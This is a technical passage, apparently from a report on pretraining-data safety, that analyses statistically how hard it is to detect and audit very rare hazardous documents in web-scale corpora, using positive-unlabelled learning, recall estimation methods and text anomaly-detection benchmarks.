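| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| 1,000 | 1.0999 | 1.000999 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 2.0 |

At a prevalence of one in a million, the ratio reaches 2 only for a kind of text that is about a million times more common among hazardous documents than among benign ones, and half of the corpus's documents of that kind are then hazardous. Text that is a thousand times more common among hazardous documents is over-represented in the corpus by only 0.1%.

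Measuring such small differences requires very large samples. If the protocols in the example were one in a million, the ratio in their region would be about 1.002. To measure the benign density there to within 0.1%, the developer would need about a million benign documents from that region. Since only 0.05% of benign text falls in the region, the whole benign sample would need about two billion documents, five times the size of a corpus of 400 million. This also assumes that the developer already knows which region to examine.

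Blanchard and colleagues prove a general bound that leads to the same conclusion. The amount by which the detector's miss rate exceeds the best achievable one is at most a constant times

(1/π)(εₙ + εₘ),

where n and m are the sizes of the unlabelled and benign samples. The errors εₙ and εₘ shrink roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. For 400 million documents that is 0.00005, and dividing by a π of one in a million gives 50. A miss rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is a worst-case bound, and a detector could do much better if the hazards were well separated from benign text. Blanchard and colleagues say that their method applies to rare anomalies if the unlabelled sample is large enough, but by this bound "large enough" means something like 100 trillion documents for an excess miss rate near 0.1.

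The non-negative risk estimate has the same difficulty when the known sample is benign rather than hazardous. The developer must estimate the loss from missed hazardous documents by subtracting the benign sample's contribution from the corpus average. For a filter that flags little, both numbers are close to 1 and differ by at most one part in a million, which sampling error easily exceeds.

### Whether prevalence can be known

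Ranking documents does not require π, the share that are hazardous, but a developer would like to know how many hazardous documents the corpus contains. Even unlimited data cannot determine this number without a further assumption. Suppose 400 documents in a corpus of 400 million are hazardous. The same corpus and benign text would also be consistent with 4,000 hazardous documents if the extra 3,600 were distributed exactly like ordinary text. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share of unusual documents that can explain the difference between the corpus and the benign text.

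This smallest share is the true prevalence if the hazardous distribution is irreducible, meaning that it is not itself a mixture with the benign distribution as one component. Irreducibility is easy to accept when the labelled text is benign, because it holds if some kind of ordinary document, such as a cricket report, is never hazardous. Any mixture containing the benign distribution would include some cricket reports. On a set of such documents, called an anchor set, f₊ is zero, so f/f₋ is exactly 1 − π and the developer can in principle calculate the prevalence.

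When the labelled examples are hazardous, the anchor set must be a region that contains hazardous documents and no benign ones. Bekker and Davis rank the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest: full separation of the classes, an anchor set, and irreducibility. When hazardous and benign documents overlap heavily in topic, even the anchor set assumption may fail.

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, give an efficient way to estimate the proportion π. Applied to benign text and a corpus, the method tries different values of π. For each value, it subtracts 1 − π times the benign distribution from the corpus distribution and rescales the remainder. If the value is too small, the remainder has negative density somewhere, so it can't be a distribution of documents. The estimate is the smallest value that leaves a valid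 distribution, with some tolerance for sampling error.

Under a condition slightly more general than an anchor set, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated prevalence shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. With 400 million documents in each sample, 1/√n is about 0.00005, fifty times a prevalence of one in a million. With only one million vetted benign documents, it is 0.001, a thousand times that prevalence. The theorem also applies only above a minimum sample size, which grows as 1/π², where π is the prevalence. At one in a million and 95% confidence, the minimum is over 100 trillion documents, even if the other constants are as favourable as possible.

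The exception is a region almost free of benign text. In a region holding half of a 400-million-document corpus, the count varies by about 10,000 documents by chance, so 400 hazardous ones would go unnoticed. If the region holds only one in a million benign documents, the expected benign count is 400 and varies by about 20, so another 400 hazardous documents would be obvious.

But the developer has to know that the region is nearly empty of benign text. A sample of one million benign documents would contain, on average, one document from the region, which is too few to distinguish a benign share of one in a million from two in a million. The developer would need another source of knowledge, such as an expert who knows a notation that only weapons designers use. The developer could then search for that notation directly and would hardly need to estimate π.

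The two samples can provide a lower bound on prevalence. Blanchard and colleagues derive one that holds for any pair of distributions, and a developer can use it to test whether a corpus contains any unusual documents. They also prove that no useful upper bound holds for every pair, because hazardous text could be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from benign text. Comparing the samples may therefore provide evidence that a corpus contains hazards, but it can never show that the corpus is clean. The proof does not cover finite feature spaces, but the number of possible documents is far too large for that exception to help.

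### Topics missing from the benign sample

The argument so far assumes that the benign sample has the same distribution as the benign part of the corpus. If it does not, the method flags whatever the sample lacks. Suppose a harmless topic makes up 1% of a corpus of 400 million documents but is absent from the benign sample, perhaps because it concerns a video game newer than the sample. If one document in a million is hazardous, the corpus contains 400 hazardous documents and four million on the harmless topic, which is 10,000 times as many.

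It also ranks first, because the estimated benign density there is zero and the ratio f/f₋ is infinite. The estimate of π is about 1% instead of 0.0001%. A larger corpus does not reduce this error, which comes from the choice of benign sample.

Much smaller mismatches are enough to cause problems. If a topic makes up 10% of the corpus and 9.9% of the benign sample, its ratio is about 1.01. This is higher than the ratio of 1.001 for text that is a thousand times more common among hazardous documents than benign ones, so the topic ranks above that text. The developer could compare documents only with others on the same topic, but each comparison would then use less data.

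Drawing the benign sample at random from the corpus removes this systematic mismatch. But an unvetted sample has the same distribution as the corpus, so there is no difference to find. Even if experts vet 10,000 random documents, the sample has a 37% chance of missing a harmless topic that makes up one in 10,000 documents. That topic has 40,000 documents in the full corpus, a hundred times the number of hazardous documents.

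Blanchard and colleagues propose a fallback for a corpus that may contain no anomalies. The developer adds a small number of artificial anomalies to the unlabelled sample, spread evenly over the feature space, and the detector then defaults to looking for low benign density. They note that the artificial examples could instead follow any other guess about what anomalies are like, so a developer could use substitute positives. If one document in a million is hazardous, and the developer adds one substitute per thousand documents, substitutes would outnumber real hazards a thousand to one. The detector would mostly learn to find text like the substitutes, so the developer might as well label them as positives.

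### Substitutes against the raw corpus

With substitutes as the labelled positives, the rarity of real hazards becomes an advantage, because the developer can treat a random draw of documents as benign with almost no error. Bekker and Davis call this assumption naive. If the prevalence is one in a million, a draw of 200,000 documents contains 0.2 hazardous ones on average and has an 82% chance of containing none. Even at one in 10,000, only about 20 of the 200,000 documents would have the wrong label. The correction term π R₊⁻ is then negligible, and positive-unlabelled learning reduces to ordinary classification.

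The substitutes may still not be representative of hazardous text. If they have density q(x), the classifier learns to rank documents by q/f₋ instead of f₊/f₋. A kind of hazardous text with no counterpart among the substitutes gets a low score, and adding unlabelled documents does not correct this.

Theory has a partial account of unrepresentative positives. Bekker and Davis describe the labelled examples as a biased sample in which a positive with features x has a label with probability e(x), called its propensity. The labelled density is then

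(e(x)/c) f₊(x),

where c is the average propensity. If the developer knows e(x), they can correct for it. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, work out the bias if they do not. The estimated risk is wrong by π times the covariance, over all positives, between e(x)/c and the difference in penalty between keeping and flagging a document. In practice this means that the estimate is off whenever the positives that are more likely to have labels are also easier or harder to recognise. Changing the loss function does not remove the bias, because it comes from how someone selected the labelled examples.

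Bekker and Davis show that the ranking of documents stays correct under biased labelling if a document's chance of being labelled depends only on the probability that it is hazardous, and rises with that probability. A set of substitutes that over-represented blatant cases in this way could still produce a good filter. But substitutes can be biased in other ways, for example towards the subjects their author thought of. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, a 2025 conference paper, criticises existing methods for requiring either an estimate of every example's chance of being labelled or overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a more general assumption about how labels arise.

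Most of this theory still assumes that the labelled examples are real positives, selected unevenly. A machine-written protocol may not resemble any document a weapons specialist would write, in which case no propensity function describes it. Reweighting also cannot help where the propensity e(x) is zero, because there are no labelled examples there to give more weight to.

The same uncertainty affects evaluation. The share of labelled positives that a filter flags is an unbiased estimate of its recall if they are a random sample of all positives, but if they are substitutes, it measures only recall on the substitutes. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct other performance measures for the positives hidden among unlabelled data if their proportion, π, is known. This correction hardly matters here for the false-alarm rate, since one hazardous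 document in a million changes the measured rate by at most a millionth. But precision equals π times recall divided by the share of documents flagged, so an estimate of π that is fifty times too high makes the estimated precision fifty times too high.

### Tests on rare positives

Most experiments on positive-unlabelled learning use fairly balanced classes. Zavitsanos and Paliouras instead tested methods on 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of examples were positive. They kept the labels on a quarter, a half or three quarters of the positives and hid the rest among the negatives. They chose which positives to hide at random in one version, and in a harder version were more likely to hide those close to negatives. Their own method replaces the loss in the non-negative estimate with one that gives more weight to hard-to-classify examples.

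The table shows average scores when a quarter of the positives were labelled. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.06 on these datasets.

| Method | Random labelling | Biased labelling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees, unlabelled treated as negative | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Boosted trees, non-negative estimate | 0.43 | 0.40 |
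| Random forest adapted to unlabelled data | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Boosted trees, Zavitsanos and Paliouras's method | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Boosted trees, all true labels | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of estimate. With a five-layer neural network instead of boosted trees, the non-negative estimate scored only 0.12 under random labelling, and the new method scored 0.13. Zavitsanos and Paliouras left all settings at their defaults because tuning them would have required labelled negatives or further assumptions. Tuning might have improved the networks.

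Treating unlabelled examples as negative did badly in these tests, where hidden positives outnumbered labelled ones three to one. This does not contradict the case for using substitutes against a raw corpus, because hidden positives would be much rarer there. A developer with thousands of substitutes and 200,000 random documents would expect at most a few dozen hidden hazards.

Zavitsanos and Paliouras also tested their method with wrong values of π, from a quarter to four times the true value. It remained fairly accurate, though accuracy fell most when the value was much too low. This suggests that the method tolerates modest errors, but an estimate of a one-in-a-million prevalence could be wrong by far more than a factor of four.

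Zavitsanos and Paliouras ran their most realistic test on 47,086 annual financial reports from US companies, 1% of which contained misstatements. Investigators often discover a misstatement years later, so the test hid every training label that nobody would have known by the test year, which removed about 40% of the positive labels. Zavitsanos and Paliouras then ranked each year's reports and checked as many from the top as there were misstatements that year. With a neural network that treated unlabelled reports as negative, 17.6% of the checked reports were misstated. With their method, the same network reached 19.1% and boosted trees reached 20.0%.

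That test hid labels according to real discovery dates, so it is a better guide to practice than tests that hide them at random. But four out of five top-ranked reports were false alarms, even though positives were ten thousand times more common than one in a million. None of the experiments used text. At one in a million, a collection of 47,086 documents would most likely contain no hazardous documents.

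## How rarity limits precision and the counting of misses

A filter can do very well on a balanced test and still be wrong about almost every document it flags. The corpus in the earlier example has 400 million documents, 400 of them hazardous. A filter with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch 380 of the hazardous documents, but it would also flag 1% of the benign ones, or about 4 million. Its precision would be 0.0095%, or about one hazardous document in every 10,500 flagged.

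### The base-rate calculation

Precision is π times recall divided by the share of documents flagged. With r for recall and α for the false-positive rate, that gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)α).

When π is one in a million, false alarms far outnumber hits unless the false-positive rate α is also tiny. A precision of 10% allows nine false alarms for each hit, or 3,420 for 380 hits. Out of 400 million benign documents, that is a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, more than a thousand times lower than 1%.

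Better recall would hardly raise precision. A filter that caught all 400 hazardous documents, with the same 1% of false alarms, would have a precision of 0.0100% instead of 0.0095%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that watches computer systems for break-ins.

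The table shows how the problem grows with rarity, for a filter with 95% recall.

| Prevalence | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Flagged documents per hazardous one | False-positive rate needed for 10% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 2 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 106 | 0.086% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0095% | 10,500 | 0.00086% |

The developer can at least measure α without labels, by counting the share of the corpus that the filter flags.

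### When low precision is acceptable

If the developer deletes whatever the filter flags, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate loses them 1% of the corpus. The strictest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used deleted every document their blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They found that this did little harm on most benchmarks, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. At a rate of 8.42%, the developer in the example would delete about 34 million documents to remove at most 400 hazardous ones.

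But most of the loss would be in the fields closest to the hazard. In the earlier example, ordinary chemistry made up 1% of the corpus, so a 1% false-positive rate could in principle remove all of the chemistry.

Low precision is much harder to accept when someone has to read the flagged documents, for instance to collect real positives for training a better classifier. At five minutes a document and 1,800 working hours a year, 4 million documents would take one reviewer about 185 years. A false-positive rate of 9 in a million would leave only 3,800 documents to read, or about two months' work.

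A slower and more accurate classifier could recheck the flagged documents before any human sees them. If it let through one false alarm in a thousand, about 4,000 false alarms would remain. But it would have to reach that rate on the benign documents that most resemble hazards, because the first classifier has already cleared the easy ones. It would also miss some hazardous documents. If each stage has 95% recall and their misses are independent, the two together catch about 90% of the hazardous documents.

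### Published counts of harmful text

The rate of one in a million is an assumption. No one seems to have published a measurement of how common weapons-relevant text is in any web corpus, and the closest studies count other things.

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched for extremist speech in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. Four language models classified 200,000 randomly chosen documents under three definitions of extremism, and another model rechecked every document they flagged. Depending on the model and the definition, between 150 and 286 documents passed both checks, or about one in 1,300 to one in 700. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that had passed and judged only 10 extremist. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. If a third of all the documents that passed are extremist,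 the rate is roughly one in 4,000, although 30 documents are too few for a reliable estimate.

Nikolaev and Mattheis present their figures as a lower bound because they had no way to look for misses. They could not recheck every discarded document, and they expected a random sample to contain too few extremist ones to give a good estimate. They "concede defeat" even though the prevalence they faced was perhaps 250 times higher than the one in the example.

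Broader categories give much higher figures. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, prompted a language model to label 3 million web pages from three large collections, and it classed 2.1% to 4.1% of them as toxic. Their five categories of harm, which include sexual content and illegal activities, do not cover weapons of mass harm.

*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a searchable index of the training data for Apertus, an open language model. About 2.96 million English documents in the index contain at least one term from a short list of dangerous chemicals. The most frequent terms name compounds familiar to the public, and most mentions probably have nothing to do with making weapons. The count also isn't an upper limit on hazardous text, because a dangerous document about biology might contain none of the terms.

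### What a clean sample proves

The filter in the example keeps about 396 million documents, of which 20, or about one in 20 million, are hazardous. Suppose experts read 100,000 of the kept documents, chosen at random, and find no hazardous ones.

If a share p of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance that n random ones are all benign is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After finding no hazardous documents in a random sample of 100,000, the experts can say with 95% confidence that at most 3 in 100,000 kept documents are hazardous, or about 11,900 of the 396 million. The sample had only a 0.5% chance of including any of the 20 misses. Even with 200 misses, 95% of such samples would be clean.

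The table shows what a developer could claim after reading different numbers of kept documents and finding no hazards. The last column assumes the developer knows the filter caught 380 hazards.

| Kept documents read | Reviewer-years | Upper bound on misses | Lower bound on recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,399 | 0.1 | 495,000 | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 4.6 | 11,900 | 3% |
| 1 million | 46 | 1,190 | 24% |
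| 10 million | 460 | 119 | 76% |
| 59 million | 2,750 | 20 | 95% |

In the last row, if the filter missed 20 documents, a sample of 59 million would contain three of them on average and would contain none only about 5% of the time. To pass this test reliably, the filter would have to miss far fewer than 20.

A developer might prefer a single best estimate to a bound. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the usual one. Reviewers read a random sample from the flagged documents and another from the kept documents. The share of positives in each sample, multiplied by the number of documents it was drawn from, gives estimates H of the hits and M of the misses. Estimated recall is then

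H / (H + M).

Webber shows that this estimate tends to be too high when positives are rare and samples are small. In his illustration, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its true recall is 25%, but the estimate averages 31% with samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents. If a sample of kept documents contains no positives, the estimate is 100%. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own systems an incentive to keep the sample small. In the filtering example, a developer who read 100,000 kept documents would report perfect recall 99.5% of the time.

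Webber's remedy is to report an interval. After testing several kinds, he recommends one that simulates how many positives each side could plausibly contain, given the samples, and calculates recall for each simulated pair. If we take the 380 hits as known, his method gives a 95% interval for recall from about 4% to over 99% after 100,000 clean readings.

Meta faces the same difficulty when it samples views of posts to estimate how many were of posts that broke its rules. For the rarest violations, it finds too few examples to estimate a rate, so it publishes only an upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda, 400 times the prevalence assumed here.

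### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers use software to find the documents relevant to a lawsuit among very large collections, and they need evidence that it has not left too many behind. *Elusion* is their term for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines it as

elusion = misses / (misses + benign documents kept).

An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample, assuming the reviewers label the sample correctly. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the profession developed an odd fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, because that size gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percent of 396 million documents is about 8 million.

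Low elusion also does not imply high recall. A filter that flagged nothing would have zero recall, but its elusion in the example would be only one in a million, so it would pass almost any elusion test. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how vendors sell these methods, argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

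### Choosing which documents to read

The filter's scores offer a way to read more efficiently. In sampling by score band, the developer divides the kept documents into bands and samples some bands more heavily than others. If band s has Nₛ documents, and reviewers read nₛ of them and find rₛ hazardous, the estimated number of misses is

M = Σ Nₛ rₛ / nₛ.

If reviewers read a random sample from every band, the estimate is unbiased even when the scores are poor. It becomes more accurate only if prevalence differs between the bands. Meta similarly samples more heavily from the parts of its platforms where violations are more likely.

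Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 100,000 kept documents with the highest scores. A developer who reads that whole band will find all 15 and can delete them. The other five are somewhere among the remaining 395.9 million documents, and reading 100,000 of those without finding any would still leave an upper bound of about 11,900 misses. Dividing the documents into bands makes misses easier to find but hardly lowers the upper bound, because the low-scoring documents could include a kind of hazard that the filter doesn't detect.

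*Importance sampling* takes this further by giving every document its own chance of selection. If each of n draws picks document i with probability qᵢ, the estimate is

M = (1/n) Σ yᵢ / qᵢ,

where the sum is over the documents drawn and yᵢ is 1 for a hazardous document and 0 for a benign one. It requires qᵢ to be known, and to be above zero for every document that might be hazardous.

If a developer makes 100,000 draws, half from the top band and half from everything else, each hazardous document drawn from the top band adds 2 to the estimate and each one drawn from the rest adds about 7,900. The developer has only a 0.06% chance of drawing any of the five misses outside the top band, so the estimate will almost always be around 15 and very occasionally nearly 8,000. Over many runs, the estimates average out to the correct value of 20, but nobody would run the procedure often enough to benefit.

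*Prediction-powered inference* uses a model's judgements on all the kept documents and human judgements on a few. A strong language model labels each of the N kept documents as hazardous (ŷᵢ = 1) or benign (ŷᵢ = 0). Experts then label n random ones, and the developer uses their labels to correct the model's total:

M = Σ ŷᵢ + (N/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ).

The first sum is over all the kept documents, and the second is over those the experts read. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is bad, as long as the experts are right and their sample is random. If the model is good, the corrections are small and the estimate is much more precise than one from the expert labels alone.

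At a prevalence of one in 20 million, the rule of three also applies to the model's mistakes. If the model and the experts agree on all 100,000 documents, the model could still be wrong about as many as 11,900 of the kept documents. A single disagreement would change the estimate by 3,960 documents. The developer may have good reason to believe that the model is more accurate than that, but the reason would have to come from outside the sample.

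### Planting known documents

The developer can avoid the rarity problem by inserting k known hazardous documents into the corpus before filtering and counting the number c that the filter flags. The estimated recall is c/k. If the filter flags 95 out of 100, a 95% interval for recall is about 89% to 98%, whatever the size of the corpus. If one document in a million is hazardous, a random sample would need about 100 million documents to include 100 hazardous ones. Before training begins, the developer can remove any inserted documents that the filter missed, because they know where those documents are.

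The closest thing to a real trial comes from work on a different problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including one that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two monthly web crawls had captured 36 pages from one such maze. A search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus built from those crawls, found only one of the 36 pages. FineWeb's language filter had rated that page as English with 98.5% confidence.

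The pages made up less than one in ten million of the documents searched, but their known origin made it possible to estimate how often such pages survive FineWeb's general cleaning. One of the 36 pages survived, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 15% for the survival rate. This cleaning is not a hazard filter, and the estimate applies only to pages like these.

That restriction matters more for a safety filter. The method assumes that the filter is as likely to flag a planted document as a real one, which is doubtful when the planted documents are substitutes for real hazardous ones. The planted documents should also go through the same text extraction, cleaning and truncation as the rest of the corpus. Otherwise they may be tidier than real web pages and easier for the filter to recognise.

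### Comparing two filters

*Capture-recapture* comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies the idea to two authors who separately search a set of papers when preparing a literature survey.

Suppose filter A finds 300 hazardous documents and filter B finds 280, with 250 in common. Filter A has caught 250 of B's 280, or 89%. If the two filters miss documents independently, A should have caught about the same share of all the hazardous documents, so the estimated total is

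300 × 280 / 250 = 336.

Together the filters found 330 different documents, so the estimate implies that about six more were missed by both. The method needs only the number of documents both filters found and the number each found alone, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains for two inspectors looking for faulty goods. But these counts must include only confirmed finds, so someone has to read what each filter flags, which is practical only if both filters have high precision.

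The corpus contains 400 hazardous documents, so the estimate is much less accurate than its standard error of about three documents suggests. The counts would be the same if the filters behaved independently on 336 of these documents and the other 64 were written in a way that neither filter recognises. They would also be the same if there were 6,400 such unrecognised documents instead of 64, because documents that both filters are bound to miss don't affect the counts.

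Two filters trained on the same substitutes are likely to miss the same documents, which makes the estimate too low. A blocklist and a language model built from different sources would be a better pair. The estimate is too high if one filter mainly detects chemistry and the other biology, because they find few of the same documents.

Adding more filters helps a little. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a committee of several finders to decide when a document review can stop. In its simplest form, Chao's estimate of the number of documents that nobody found is

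f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₁ is the number that exactly one finder caught and f₂ the number that exactly two caught. If 40 documents were caught once and 50 twice, the estimate is 16. This allows for some documents being harder to find than others, and statisticians usually treat it as a lower bound for that reason. It still cannot count documents that no finder could have caught.

### Recall on substitutes

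Most developers test a filter on substitutes that they held back from training. Suppose a filter catches 99% of these substitutes, and that 300 of the 400 hazardous documents in the corpus resemble them while 100 do not. If the filter catches 99% of the first group and half of the second, it finds 347 documents, and its recall on the corpus is 87%. If it catches none of the second group, its recall is 74%. Testing it on ten thousand more substitutes would make the 99% estimate more precise, but that estimate would still overstate recall on the corpus.

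How developers collect test documents can also hide misses. Mendu and colleagues wrote a prompt intended to catch every page with even a remote connection to their categories of harm, and report 100% recall on around 200 pages. Even if those pages had been a random sample of harmful pages, the rule of three would allow a miss rate of up to 1.5%. But they came from search engine queries on each topic, so the test included only pages that a topic search could find.

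Mendu and colleagues then used this prompt to reduce a million random web pages to about 50,000 candidates, and built a test set from the candidates plus some unrelated pages. On this test set, a second, more selective prompt had 79% recall for toxic pages. That figure excludes toxic pages that the first prompt missed, because they were never candidates. The hand checks by Chen and colleagues could not reveal misses either, because they covered only flagged documents.

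### When reviewers make mistakes

All of these methods depend on human labels, and at this prevalence even a very small rate of labelling errors can dominate the estimate. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one benign document in a thousand hazardous. In a sample of 100,000 kept documents, they would report about 100 hazards, although the sample most likely contains none. Scaling that rate up to all 396 million kept documents gives an estimate of 396,000 misses instead of 20.

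There is a standard correction. If reviewers recognise a share s of hazardous documents and wrongly report a share e of benign ones, then

true share = (reported share − e) / (s − e).

The correction works only if s and e are known accurately. If e is 0.1% but the developer has measured it as 0.09%, the corrected estimate is still too high by more than 40,000 documents. For the correction to be useful here, the developer would have to measure e to within about one in 20 million, which would take more reading than the original task.

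Rereading the reported hazards works better, because there are only about 100 of them and a panel can discuss each one. Meta may have two people review a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. If a second reviewer made independent mistakes at the same rate, the combined false-report rate would fall to one in a million. That would still produce about 396 false misses, 20 times the true number of misses. The mistakes would not be independent, though, since an ambiguous document can mislead both reviewers. The two experts who labelled Mendu and colleagues' test set each had more than five years' experience, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

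Changes in reviewing can also look like changes in the content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that showed adult nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and a changed review process. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) had reported a similar apparent increase, with no actual rise in views of such content. A shift of 0.03 percentage points in the labelling of the 396 million kept documents would add or remove almost 120,000 apparent misses.

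Reviewers can also overlook a real hazard. If they recognise only 80% of hazardous documents, the upper bound after 100,000 clean readings rises from 11,900 to about 14,900. That increase is modest, but the recognition rate could fall much lower after months of reading only harmless text, because reviewers may well stop expecting anything else. The developer can measure the rate by planting known hazardous documents among those under review.

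Reviewers should not know which documents the filter flagged. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* compares reviewers who know or can guess the earlier decision to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. It argues that there is no limit to how wrong an estimate based on their reviews could be. A developer can guard against this by mixing flagged and kept documents and hiding the scores.

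## Benchmark experiments on detecting unusual text

Experiments with one-class methods on documents go back at least to 2001, when Manevitz and Yousef tried one-class support vector machines for information retrieval. According to Khan and Madden, Manevitz and Yousef used their own version, based on identifying outliers.

Later researchers built detectors for text. In 2019, Ruff and colleagues published Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), which allows ordinary text to have several themes. It uses ready-made word vectors to learn a set of "context vectors", one for each theme, and scores a text by its average distance from them. Manolache, Brad and Burceanu's DATE (2021) instead trains a neural network to detect changes in ordinary text with some words masked or replaced. It then flags text that doesn't fit the patterns the network learned.

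Three recent benchmarks test a simpler two-step method, in which a language model turns each text into an embedding and a general-purpose detector scores the embedding. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs eight detectors with two embedding models on eight datasets, and also tests CVDD, DATE and one other specialised method. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs eight detectors with eight embedding models on six datasets, but includes no methods built specially for text. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025; revised August 2026) is the largest of the three, with 330 combinations of detector and embedding on each of 12 datasets, and also tests CVDD and DATE.

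### How the anomalies are made

All three benchmarks reuse text-classification datasets and treat some categories as normal and others as anomalous. In one news dataset, for example, *NLP-ADBench* treats world news as the anomaly and sport, business and technology as normal. Xiao and Fan treat psychology abstracts as normal and abstracts from six other fields as anomalies.

These tests measure whether a detector can pick up a change of topic. World news isn't dangerous, and a detector that can tell it from sport may not be able to tell one chemistry paper from another. The categories are also a loose guide to what is unusual. *NLP-ADBench* prints two sample anomalies from this news collection, and they are reports on US and Indian share prices. Business news is one of the normal categories, so a detector is penalised for classing these reports as normal.

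### Simple detectors with strong embeddings

Xiao and Fan found that elaborate detectors had no advantage over simple ones when the embeddings came from large language models. Distance to the nearest neighbours had the highest average AUC, 0.907. The one-class support vector machine averaged 0.897, and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary vectors, averaged 0.895. CVDD scored 0.711 and DATE 0.694.

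The comparison overstates the performance of the two-step methods, because each of their scores uses whichever embedding did best on the test data. A developer without labelled anomalies can't choose an embedding that way. Averaged over all 33 embeddings, the nearest-neighbour score falls to 0.777. CVDD was also limited to two older embeddings because running it on large models takes too much compute. On one of these, GloVe, it scored 0.711 and the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.676. The choice of embedding seems to matter more than the choice of detector.

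Results also vary between benchmarks that use the same source collection. DATE scored 0.94 on spam text messages in *NLP-ADBench* but 0.73 in the tests by Xiao and Fan. On film reviews, the best method in *NLP-ADBench* was ECOD, which looks for extreme values in each coordinate of the embedding. It scored 0.74 with an OpenAI embedding. Xiao and Fan tried ECOD with 33 embeddings, including that one, and it never scored above 0.48. The benchmarks prepared and divided the texts differently, which may explain some of the differences. Still, a developer could hardly choose a detector from the published rankings.

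A small embedding model is sometimes enough, which is encouraging for corpus filtering. On email spam, Cao and colleagues got their best score, 0.967, from a model with 23 million parameters. It processed 3,578 emails in 3.6 seconds, while OpenAI's largest embedding model took 206 seconds for the same emails. At the small model's speed, one machine could embed 400 million texts of that length in under five days.

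### Change of meaning and change of source

Text can be unusual because of what it says or where it comes from. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) calls these semantic shift and background shift. A semantic shift changes the features that matter for the task, as when a news collection receives stories on a new subject. A background shift changes the genre, style or source. For example, film and book reviews may use the same words of praise, but the surrounding vocabulary differs.

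The experiments compared two detectors. The first used a language model trained on ordinary text and measured its perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts a given text. The second used a classifier that sorts ordinary texts into categories, and flagged texts that the classifier could not place with confidence. The second detector needs category labels for the ordinary text but no examples of anomalies.

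| What changed | AUC, perplexity | AUC, classifier confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subject of news stories | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Category of encyclopedia entries | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Source or style, 12 pairs of datasets | 0.68–0.99 | 0.45–0.86 |

Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons where the source changed. In one of them, it separated two sets of film reviews, which differed in length and came from different collections, with an AUC of 0.98. Its AUC was only 0.60 on news stories about new subjects. Perplexity therefore responds much more strongly to a text's source than to its subject.

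This is a poor match for the hazards that a filter most needs to catch. A dangerous protocol written in the style of a journal article differs from ordinary articles in meaning but hardly at all in background. A protocol posted on an obscure forum might have a high perplexity, but so would the forum's harmless posts.

Classifier confidence might not help with the journal article either, because a classifier trained to recognise chemistry would probably assign the protocol to chemistry with high confidence. Similarly, Arora, Huang and He found that when a classifier still worked well on text from a new source, its confidence stayed high and detection was close to guessing.

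To measure the effect of overlap without error from imperfect models, they simulated data with 200 features, 40 of them meaningful, and scored it using the exact distributions. Both methods were almost perfect when anomalies shared none of the meaningful features with ordinary items, and no better than guessing when anomalies shared them all.

### When anomalies share the normal topic

The results for nearest-neighbour detection in Xiao and Fan's benchmark show how much the task matters.

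| Normal text | Anomalies | AUC, best embedding | AUC, average over embeddings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One category of encyclopedia entry | Four other categories | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.95 |
| Newswire on earnings and acquisitions | Newswire on other subjects | 0.97 | 0.85 |
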